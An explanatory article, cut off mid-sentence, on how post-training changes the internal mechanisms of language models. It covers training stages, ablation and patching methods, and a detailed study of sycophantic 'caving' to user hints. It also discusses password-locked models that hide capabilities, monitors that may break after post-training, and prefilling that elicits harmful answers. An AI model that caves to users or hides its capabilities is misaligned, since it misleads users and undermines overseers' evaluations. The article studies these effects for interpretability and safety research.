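# Mechanisms that post-training creates in language models and that the pretrained model lacks

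## Pretraining, post-training and what a mechanism is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the model in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

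Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have compared models before and after post-training. Most of what they find in the post-trained model was already in the base model in some form. But a few studies report mechanisms that the base model seems to lack. To judge these reports, a reader needs to know what each training stage rewards and how researchers establish that a part of the network does anything.

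### Pretraining

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the average of

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. At one in a hundred it is 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the answers.

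A base model therefore continues text. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may write more questions, because many web pages list questions.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gives the clearest public view of the whole process, because it publishes the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 first trained the smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens of text such as web pages, scientific papers and code. It then used 100 billion tokens of selected and partly synthetic text, a step that developers call midtraining, and another 50 billion with long documents, so that the model could take in more text at once. The result is the base model. For the 32-billion version, these steps took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took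 about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

Ai2 (2026) has since released Olmo Hybrid, which combines the attention layers described below with recurrent layers. The comparisons of base and post-trained models mostly involve ordinary transformers like Olmo 3.

### The stages of post-training

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Olmo 3 keeps the stages in the same order.

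Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but the text is now a prompt with an example response, and developers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens, so the model learns to imitate the responses. Tülu 3's SFT data has about 939,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the responses. SFT on another model's responses is called distillation, and it can introduce patterns that the base model would rarely have produced.

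Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with pairs. For a prompt $x$, someone or something has marked one response, $y_c$, as better than another, $y_r$. Training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much a response's probability has changed since the stage began. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the bracket is zero and $\sigma$ gives one half. The objective improves when the preferred response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's, so it can improve even while both responses become less likely.

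A model can improve from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses even when imitation no longer helps. Further SFT on responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made Olmo 3's reasoning model worse. Ettinger and colleagues then used DPO on pairs in which the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. This raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 70.7%.

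Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own responses instead of ready-made ones. A scoring program or another model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Tülu 3, a response gets a fixed reward if a checker confirms it, for instance because the answer to a maths problem is right or the text has exactly three paragraphs, as required. Otherwise it gets no reward. Olmo 3 uses a variant of GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. In this variant, each response is weighted by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are right and each right one gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right ones more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and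 the model learns nothing from the group.

Each step of this kind of RL can only strengthen something the model already produces occasionally, but thousands of small steps can move the model far from where it began, so the process could still create new mechanisms. Earlier recipes also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, while Olmo 3's recipe omits that penalty.

The stages do not all push the same way. The 8-billion version of Tülu 3 scored 76.2% on a test of grade-school maths after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RL, while its average on safety tests went down from 93.1 to 87.2 and then 85.5. Anyone who finds something new in a final model will want to know which stage brought it in, and for a few families the public checkpoints allow that. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training that draws on many of them, lists their names, including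 these:

| Family | Base model | Final model | Checkpoints after SFT and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | OLMo-2-1124-7B | OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | The base model's name with "-SFT" or "-DPO" added |
| Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | The final model's name with "-SFT" or "-DPO" added |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | The final model's name with "-SFT" or "-DPO" added |

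Ai2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained with RL directly from the base model. Researchers can use them to study the effect of RL without SFT and DPO.

### The chat template

A post-trained model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, in a format called the chat template, which uses fixed special tokens to mark whose turn it is. In one common template, the question "What is the capital of France?" comes after a marker that opens a turn, the word "user" and a line break. A marker that closes the turn follows the question, then a line break, the opening marker again, the word "assistant" and another line break. The reply starts after that line break.

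So the same five tokens come between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply in every conversation. Each position in the network can draw only on earlier positions, so these five tokens can carry information about the whole message, while the tokens before the message can carry none.

### Inside the network

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) called the residual stream at each token position. The vector begins as a representation of the token. Each layer in turn reads the vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

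A layer adds to the vector at each position in two steps. First, its attention heads, of which there are dozens, copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and adds a weighted sum of the information it copies from them. How a head weights positions and what it copies from them are separable properties. Then the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Since heads and MLPs all add to the same vector, one can treat the final vector as a sum and examine what each of them contributed.

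A feature is a direction in these vectors that represents something a person can name, such as "this text concerns France" or "this request is harmful". Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the vector onto that direction. Finding the directions is harder, and researchers use tools such as crosscoders and transcoders to do it.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour. The mechanism is the computation that the circuit carries out.

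### Ablation and activation patching

In simplified form, a model might complete the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris" as follows. At the position of "France", MLPs in the early layers add features of the country, including one tied to Paris. At the position of "is", an attention head in a middle layer puts most of its weight on "France" and copies that feature across. Later layers turn the feature into a high score for the token "Paris".

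The explanation's plausibility is not evidence that it is true. The head might attend to "France" but copy nothing useful from it. Researchers test the explanation by intervening on the model.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the prompt again with the head's output set to zero or, to disrupt the model less, to its average over many unrelated prompts. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 90% to 5%, the prediction depended on that head.

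Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. Here the second prompt would be "The capital of Italy is". Suppose "Paris" scores 4 points above "Rome" in the France run and 4 points below it in the Italy run. The researcher saves the head's output from the Italy run, then reruns the France prompt with that output in place of the head's own. If "Paris" then scores 3 points below "Rome", the swap accounts for 7 of the 8 points of difference between the runs, so the head carries most of the information about which country the prompt concerns.

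Ablation and patching can give different results for the same head. If a head raises the scores of all city names, ablating it will change the model's output, but patching it between these two prompts will not, because the head's output is the same in both. Ablation can also mislead. A later head may compensate for the missing one, which makes an important head seem unimportant, or the removal may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes an unimportant head seem important.

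### Why it matters whether a mechanism is new

Suppose a researcher found the France head in a base model. The public uses the assistant, which receives the question inside a chat template and replies after it. If post-training only redirected the existing mechanism, the same head still copies the country, but to a position a few tokens later, and the finding also applies to the assistant. If post-training created another mechanism for producing the answer, the finding may describe a head that the assistant no longer uses.

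This matters for safety work. A developer might look for dangerous tendencies in the base model, or build a monitor on features found there, and in either case would be assuming that the features keep their role after post-training. Redirecting existing mechanisms has a drawback too, because they remain in the model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) worry in *Beyond Safe Data* that safety training which comes only at the end may change a model's behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities much as they were.

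Circuit research offers limited evidence about how post-training changes mechanisms. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that most circuit analyses cover a single model and often a single checkpoint. It cites an exception by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found the high-level mechanisms consistent. Those checkpoints all came from pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether the mechanisms stay consistent through post-training. Sometimes researchers can't compare a post-trained model with its base version because the base version isn't public, as with Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model.

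### "Base" is a matter of degree

Comparing a model with its base version works best if the base model's training data contained nothing like post-training data. Recent base models are often trained on such data, and Olmo 3, from late 2025, is a well-documented case. Of its 100 billion midtraining tokens, about 6 billion are instructions with responses, and about 8 billion are thinking traces, the written-out reasoning that a reasoning model produces before its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of the traces, so midtraining already includes a little distillation from post-trained models. One set of traces is designed to exercise backtracking and self-evaluation.

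This is a tiny share of some six trillion tokens, but it comes near the end, and Biderman and colleagues note that later data has more influence on how a model behaves. The final long-document stage also drew two thirds of its tokens from the midtraining mix. In a trial with an intermediate version of the mix, the average score on maths tests before any post-training was 48.7 with the instructions and traces and 43.1 without them.

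Ai2 left the chat template out of Olmo 3's midtraining data and separated the messages with blank lines instead. When Ettinger and colleagues tried including the template with its special tokens, the base model began to emit those tokens in its answers, and its score on the grade-school maths test fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. With the template written in ordinary text, the score fell only to 46.02. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore seen many thousands of requests with replies, but it has not been trained on the markers that surround them in the finished assistant. When it is given a chat template, part of the input is unfamiliar, whatever mechanisms it has for handling the request itself.

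Some base models are also trained on safety data. Olmo 3's midtraining includes a sample of the Tülu 3 SFT data, where about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts concern safety or requests that a model should decline, so the sample very probably contains some refusals. Li and colleagues went much further with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They split the pretraining text into segments of roughly a hundred words and inserted a label after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. A base model made this way has been trained to judge harm throughout pretraining, so finding a harm detector in an assistant built on it would be weak evidence that post-training creates harm detectors.

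Knowing all of a base model's training data is not enough to determine what the model can do. Li and colleagues pretrained small models on text about a synthetic world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that went from a harm to a drug that causes it, but kept statements that went from drug to harm. After SFT, the models refused direct requests for a harmful drug, but they gave the harmful answer in 30.6% of cases when the researchers supplied the first word of the reply.

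## What exactly is claimed to be new

When an assistant declines a request that its base model would have answered, post-training has changed something, but the refusal alone can't show what. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes the general point that the rate of a behaviour is not enough to determine whether training removed a mechanism, created one or changed how the model uses one it already had. Researchers who report a "new mechanism" may mean any of several changes, and some of these claims are much weaker than others.

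### A toy example

Imagine a model that refuses a request whenever a certain score is above zero. In the base model the score is

$$s = 0.5h - 2$$

where $h$ is the activation of a unit that detects harmful requests. On one harmful request $h = 1$, so the score is −1.5 and the base model answers. Two developers then post-train copies of this model and get

$$\text{Model A: } s = 3h - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } s = 0.5h - 2 + 2.5u$$

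where $u$ is a new unit, which also equals 1 on this request. Both models now score 1.0, and both refuse.

Restoring the old coefficient of 0.5 on $h$ distinguishes the two models. Model A falls to −1.5 and answers again, while Model B stays at 1.0 because its coefficient never changed. Setting $u$ to zero instead lowers Model B to −1.5 and leaves Model A unaffected. The two models would also behave differently on a request with $h = 1$ and $u = 0$, but a tester who doesn't know about $u$ would find such a request only by luck.

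New mechanisms are harder to identify in real networks. Post-training normally changes weights without adding units, so a "new unit" is an existing head or MLP neuron that has begun to compute something else. The base model might also already compute $u$ but give it a coefficient of zero. In that case, training would only have connected an existing unit to the score, yet restoring the 0.5 would still leave Model B at 1.0. The only way to find out whether training created $u$ is to look for it in the base model.

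*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a test similar to the coefficient test to real models, but in the opposite direction. It copies the weights of a single head or MLP neuron from a fine-tuned model into its base model and measures how much of an internal signal for following instructions appears. It uses weights rather than activations because a component whose activations look decisive may only collect or amplify signals from earlier layers. In the models tested, the signal seems to originate in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on.

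### Five meanings of "new"

The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest.

| What training did | A test that would show it | What carries over from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Made an old circuit stronger | The same components matter in both models, and restoring their old weights undoes the change | Nearly everything except the circuit's strength |
| Connected an old circuit to a new input | Activating the circuit artificially in the base model produces the behaviour | How the circuit works, but not when it is active |
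| Gave old components a new role | The same intervention on the same component has different effects in the two models | Where to look, but not what the component does |
| Made new connections between old components | The components match, but the signal takes different paths between them | What each component does, but not how they work together |
| Created a computation with no counterpart | Fair attempts to find or elicit it in the base model all fail | Nothing about this mechanism |

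**Stronger circuits.** In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 on sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which should end in "Rebecca". The base model already has attention heads that copy the name that occurs only once. After training, one of these heads put less weight on the repeated name and copied the correct one more strongly, and more heads began doing the same job. The team found no new mechanism, even after 100 passes through the data.

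Instruction tuning can also change a model's behavior a lot while largely keeping the mechanism behind it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B followed the false statement 67.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 26.3%, but largely the same heads determined whether each version relied on the prompt or its memory. Pandere and colleagues expect tools built on a base model to work on its tuned version in such cases. That seems reasonable for finding the right heads, though a monitor with a fixed threshold would need recalibrating.

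Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on artificial encyclopedia entries, in which the wording before each fact indicates its type, for instance a country or a year. The model learned the facts but scored near zero on bare lists of the form "Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon, …", where it had to infer from the examples that the list was about countries. After fine-tuning on lists that covered half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half, so it must have been using facts from pretraining. Vasudeva and colleagues say the model learned a new access mechanism. The facts were already stored and the step that infers the type was new, so anyone who reports a new mechanism in a case like this should specify which part they mean.

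In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's accuracy its base model could reach with steering. They built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which behaviour is needed, such as checking a result, and a steering vector pushes the base model toward it. The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for models trained with RL alone, but only about 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

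The conclusion about RL is better supported than the one about distillation. The base model produced the reasoning steps, although the reasoning model determined when it produced them. The failure with distilled models is harder to interpret, because a few steering vectors may be too crude to reproduce a mechanism even if the base model has it.

One of those distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reuses at least one of its base model's representations in a new role. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base model on texts written by the reasoning model and averaged its activations shortly before each backtrack to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack about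 as well as adding a vector derived from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors point in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction), so the representation existed before fine-tuning, but the base model did not use it for backtracking.

This result covers one model and one part of the mechanism. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it would be a poor monitor for backtracking.

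**New connections.** In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. In the three tasks where they directly compare rates of change, the connections in the circuits changed two to three times as much as the components.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests how far changes in late layers depend on changes in early ones. He splits the network at a fixed layer and combines the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. Let $Y(E, L)$ be the margin by which the tuned model's preferred token beats the base model's, with early layers from $E$ and late layers from $L$. With $B$ for base and $D$ for the tuned model, he computes

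$$C = [Y(D,D) - Y(D,B)] - [Y(B,D) - Y(B,B)]$$

Each bracket is the effect of swapping in the tuned late layers. If $C$ is near zero, those layers work about as well after the base model's early layers as after the tuned ones. This was true of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.43 to the margin after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after its own. In five instruction-tuned models, the averages were 0.76 after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after the tuned ones, so most of the late layers' effect depended on something that only the tuned early layers supply.

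Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses. One model in each pair got ordinary instructions, for example to answer in JSON, and the other got meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Both complied almost perfectly. But $C$ was higher with the codes, by 5.56 for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, so different computations can produce the same behaviour. A high $C$ doesn't show whether the early layers supply an old feature through a new connection or a new feature.

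No single experiment can establish that a mechanism in the post-trained model has no counterpart in the base model. The claim is only as strong as the search for a counterpart, and that search may fail because the researchers used the wrong prompt or looked for the wrong kind of object.

### Entity tracking, from 2024 on

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why training Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list seven boxes with one object each and end with words like "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Goat-7B, a LoRA fine-tune on arithmetic, scored 82%, as did FLoat-7B, which the team made by training all of Llama's weights on the same data. Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune on user conversations, scored 67%.

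To test whether arithmetic training had built a new circuit, the researchers first identified the circuit Llama already had. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which is activation patching restricted to the path between two components. This identified 72 of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. Some detect where in the list the relevant object is, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and 40 "value fetcher" heads use it to find the object and copy it. When the researchers patched in activations from a prompt whose answer was third in its list, the model tended to name the third object in the current prompt's list, which is evidence that the circuit relies on position.

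They then kept the same 72 heads intact in all four models and replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average. Faithfulness is the accuracy that remains, divided by the full model's accuracy. The last column shows the results of the same test with the heads they later found in Goat.

| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Faithfulness | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
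| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Llama's circuit accounts for almost all of Vicuna's performance. In Goat and FLoat, the same heads outperform the full Llama model, but additional components are needed to reach their full 82% performance. A new search in each of these two models found 175 heads, which fall into the same groups and perform the same functions.

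The extra heads may not be new. Goat's 175 heads score 0.77 in the untouched Llama, well above the full Llama model, so as a set they could already do the task there. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the full model scores lower because some of its other heads work against the right answer. FLoat's circuit scores only 0.69 in Llama, which is weaker evidence. The head counts also depend partly on how many heads the researchers chose to keep before pruning, which was 90 in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model.

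To locate the improvement, the team introduced cross-model activation patching, which moves activations between two models on the same prompt. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama to the tuned model's accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also improved accuracy substantially. Llama can therefore use the tuned models' activations unchanged, which suggests that the models still encode the information in much the same way.

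The result does not show that training changed the value fetchers themselves. They come late in the relay, so their outputs include any improvement made earlier. Sun and colleagues address this problem by copying weights. In the toy example, copying the final score from Model B into the base model would also produce a refusal, but we would learn nothing about $u$. The outcome also depends on what is copied. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in certain planes raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying a low-dimensional difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%.

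Later work has narrowed the conclusion that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. Wang and colleagues object that such studies chose tasks the base model was already good at, where fine-tuning would naturally strengthen existing mechanisms. The objection applies better to GPT-2, which got the names right about 98% of the time before any fine-tuning, than to Llama, which was right 66% of the time.

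Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models can retrieve such pairs in three ways, using position, the other member of the pair, or a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 groups, position alone explained only about 20% of the behaviour for items in the middle. Prakash and colleagues compared how the models handle position, so they could have missed a change in either of the other two mechanisms. They also note that their study covered one task and three tuned models.

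A reader checking a claim that a mechanism is new can first test whether the base model already shows the behaviour with a better prompt, a steering vector or very light training, since this test could refute the claim most directly. If the base model doesn't show it, the next step is to compare circuits, to see whether both models use the same components and the same connections between them. The reader can then compare features, because an attention head can keep its place in a circuit while the information it carries changes.

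## Testing whether the base model lacks the mechanism

When researchers report that a base model lacks a mechanism, they have usually seen only that the model did not show a certain behaviour on the prompts they tried. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

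No search can cover every reasonable prompt, but a thorough one has five steps:

1. Test both models in a format that the base model can handle, and check that it can do the surrounding task.
2. Measure hits minus false alarms instead of raw rates.
3. Try to elicit the behaviour with examples in the prompt, steering, and light training on unrelated data.
4. Copy weights between the two models.
5. Calculate how large an effect these tests could have missed.

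### Format and the surrounding task

Base models can fail on the unfamiliar tokens of a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish from chat-formatted prompts, so the study gave the base model plain prompts and the post-trained model chat prompts. On introspective questions, the post-trained model used the word "philosophy" in 34% of its answers and the base model in fewer than 9%. The study acknowledges that the models differed in both training and prompt format, so post-training may account for only part of the gap. A cleaner test, which the study did not run, would give the base model a few examples in a matching format.

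Smaller details of format can matter just as much. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the Olmo 3 7B base model got 42% of MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, right. When they fixed the first two tokens of its response as a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay", accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 75% for the version that Ai2 had trained with RL. They chose this opening without using the correct answers. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to produce, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems, and picked the opening after which the answers agreed most.

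The opening works because of the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining mix and retrained the model, its accuracy after the opening "Chicken" was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. The best opening differs between models, so a tester who tries only one may pick a bad one.

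For the test to be informative, the base model must also be able to do whatever the behaviour depends on. For example, an assistant may abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. A base model that rarely gives correct answers has few to abandon, so a low count of abandoned answers is no evidence that it lacks this tendency.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose researchers inject a concept into a model's activations in half of the trials and ask whether it notices anything unusual. The post-trained model answers yes in 30% of the trials with an injection and never in the others. The base model answers yes in 42% of the trials with an injection and 41% of those without. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate is 30 points for the post-trained model and 1 point for the base model, even though the base model has the higher hit rate. Base models do raise many false alarms in real experiments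 with injected concepts.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to different responses can also reveal an ability that doesn't show in its output. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model could match responses to instructions, but it seldom wrote such responses because it gave other kinds of text a higher probability.

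### Trying to elicit the behaviour

Hewitt and colleagues also showed that a base model needs little training to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, so the training could not teach which response belongs to which instruction. A language model compared the answers of this response-only model and of the base model with those of a normally tuned model. The response-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model won 2.4%.

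Narrow training worked too, though less well. A model trained only on maths problems won 23.7% of the time and one trained only on poems 22.9%, and both gave ordinary answers to unrelated questions. Training on chess games had no such effect (2.1%), so the result depends on the training data. Three handwritten rules brought the win rate to 24.4% without changing any weights. They made the end of the response gradually more likely, penalised repeated tokens, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. Llama 2's pretraining data may contain instructions, but the two kinds of training gave similar results with an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any.

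Each way of eliciting a behaviour from the base model has a weakness. The model may copy the behaviour from examples in the prompt. A steering vector taken from the post-trained model may carry the output of the mechanism being tested for, and light training may create the mechanism. Using examples and training data that don't contain the behaviour reduces these risks.

Elicitation can also fail when the ability is there. Measuring how often this happens requires models known to have a hidden ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues built some. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred demonstrations, so a failure after ten would have been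 weak evidence that the ability was missing. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, performance stayed well below the level with the password however many demonstrations they used.

### Copying weights between the models

If post-training built a mechanism into certain heads, copying the base model's weights into those heads should weaken the behaviour. If the behaviour does not change, the copied weights are not responsible for the difference between the models, but other weights still might be. The copied heads also still receive input from the rest of the post-trained model. A null result therefore needs a positive control, which is another weight copy between the same two models that does change the behaviour.

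### How large an effect the tests could have missed

Suppose the base model fails in all of 100 independent trials. If its true success rate were 3%, this would still happen with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. In general, after $n$ failures and no successes, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 0 out of 100 leaves room for a rate of about 3%, and 0 out of 1,000 for about 0.3%.

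Such low rates matter because RL can amplify them. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses will not appear in 37% of 100-trial tests. But if RL samples eight responses per prompt, about one in 13 of these groups will contain the behaviour, and a reward can then strengthen it.

A difference between two rates is harder to estimate precisely than a single rate. In the example with planted activations, 100 trials of each kind would give the base model's 1-point difference a margin of error of about 14 points. The true difference could therefore be as large as 15 points, half that of the post-trained model. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

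These figures assume independent trials. A hundred samples from ten prompts contain less information than one sample from each of a hundred prompts. The calculation accounts only for chance, so it can't correct for a format that the base model doesn't understand.

### A worked example: following a wrong hint

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) applies most of these steps to a common failing of assistants, which it calls caving. A model that would answer a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". The paper measures caving as the share of correctly answered questions on which the model switches to the hinted option. Other hints include a fake earlier answer attributed to the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. A common explanation is that alignment training teaches models to cave, because human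 raters can prefer agreement.

In three of the five post-trained models they examined, a small set of attention heads accounted for most of the caving. Resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, pooled over four types of hint, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The team calls some of the heads involved readers, because they attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, and others writers, because they attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer.

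The comparison with base models depended heavily on format. The table shows caving to the hint on questions that both the base and post-trained versions of a model answered correctly without it.

| Model | Chat format: base | Chat format: post-trained | Plain text: base | Plain text: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 62.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
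| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 7.8% |

In chat format, post-training seems to add caving in the first four models. In plain text, the increase appears in only one of them, OLMo-2-7B. The base versions of the four models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to cave on.

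Llama's base model caved on none of 40 questions in chat format. With a sample that small, its true rate could be as high as about 7%, which is still far below the post-trained model's 47.5%. But in plain text, the same base model caved three times out of four.

The plain-text results also have a weakness. Gupta and colleagues took the highest-scoring option letter as the model's answer, but for base models this matched what the model wrote in only 60% to 93% of cases. When they scored the written answers instead, every change kept its direction, but OLMo's increase was no longer significant.

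Next they tested what makes the model cave to hints in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, and tested it on 400 questions chosen because Meta's post-trained Llama caves on them. The tuned models picked the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for the base model and 80% for Tulu 3 after SFT on 939,000 examples. Models tuned on 200 coding examples instead picked it 81% to 91% of the time. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's model undid 54% to 73% of the switches after training on assistant examples and 37% to 58% after training on code, while resetting random sets of heads undid at most 4%.

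The best evidence that the heads predate post-training comes from an experiment on the base model with no further training. The team placed eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question, and the model began to give in to the user in chat format. Resetting three reader heads and three writer heads reversed 53% of these cases, compared with at most 7% for random sets. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, likewise found that the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B share most of the heads that carry a user's stated opinion.

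The user and assistant markers seem to matter. On 41 test items that the base model got right in both conditions, it switched away from the correct answer on 19 after the exchanges with markers and on none after the same text without them. But these items came from only 11 questions, and Gupta and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance.

For the weight test, they copied the query and output weights from the Llama base model into the readers and writers of Tulu 3's SFT model. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Caving was 81% to 82% afterward, compared with 80% before. As a positive control, they copied the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model, which raised caving from 21% to 90%. This also raised accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%, so those layers probably supply much of the ability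 to handle the chat format.

RL did increase susceptibility, the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. When the team compared Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints from before and after the final RL stage, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, where RL had barely changed the weights.

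To locate the change, the team ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other one, the donor, produced on the same prompt. They did this in the six layers just below the first reader and measured

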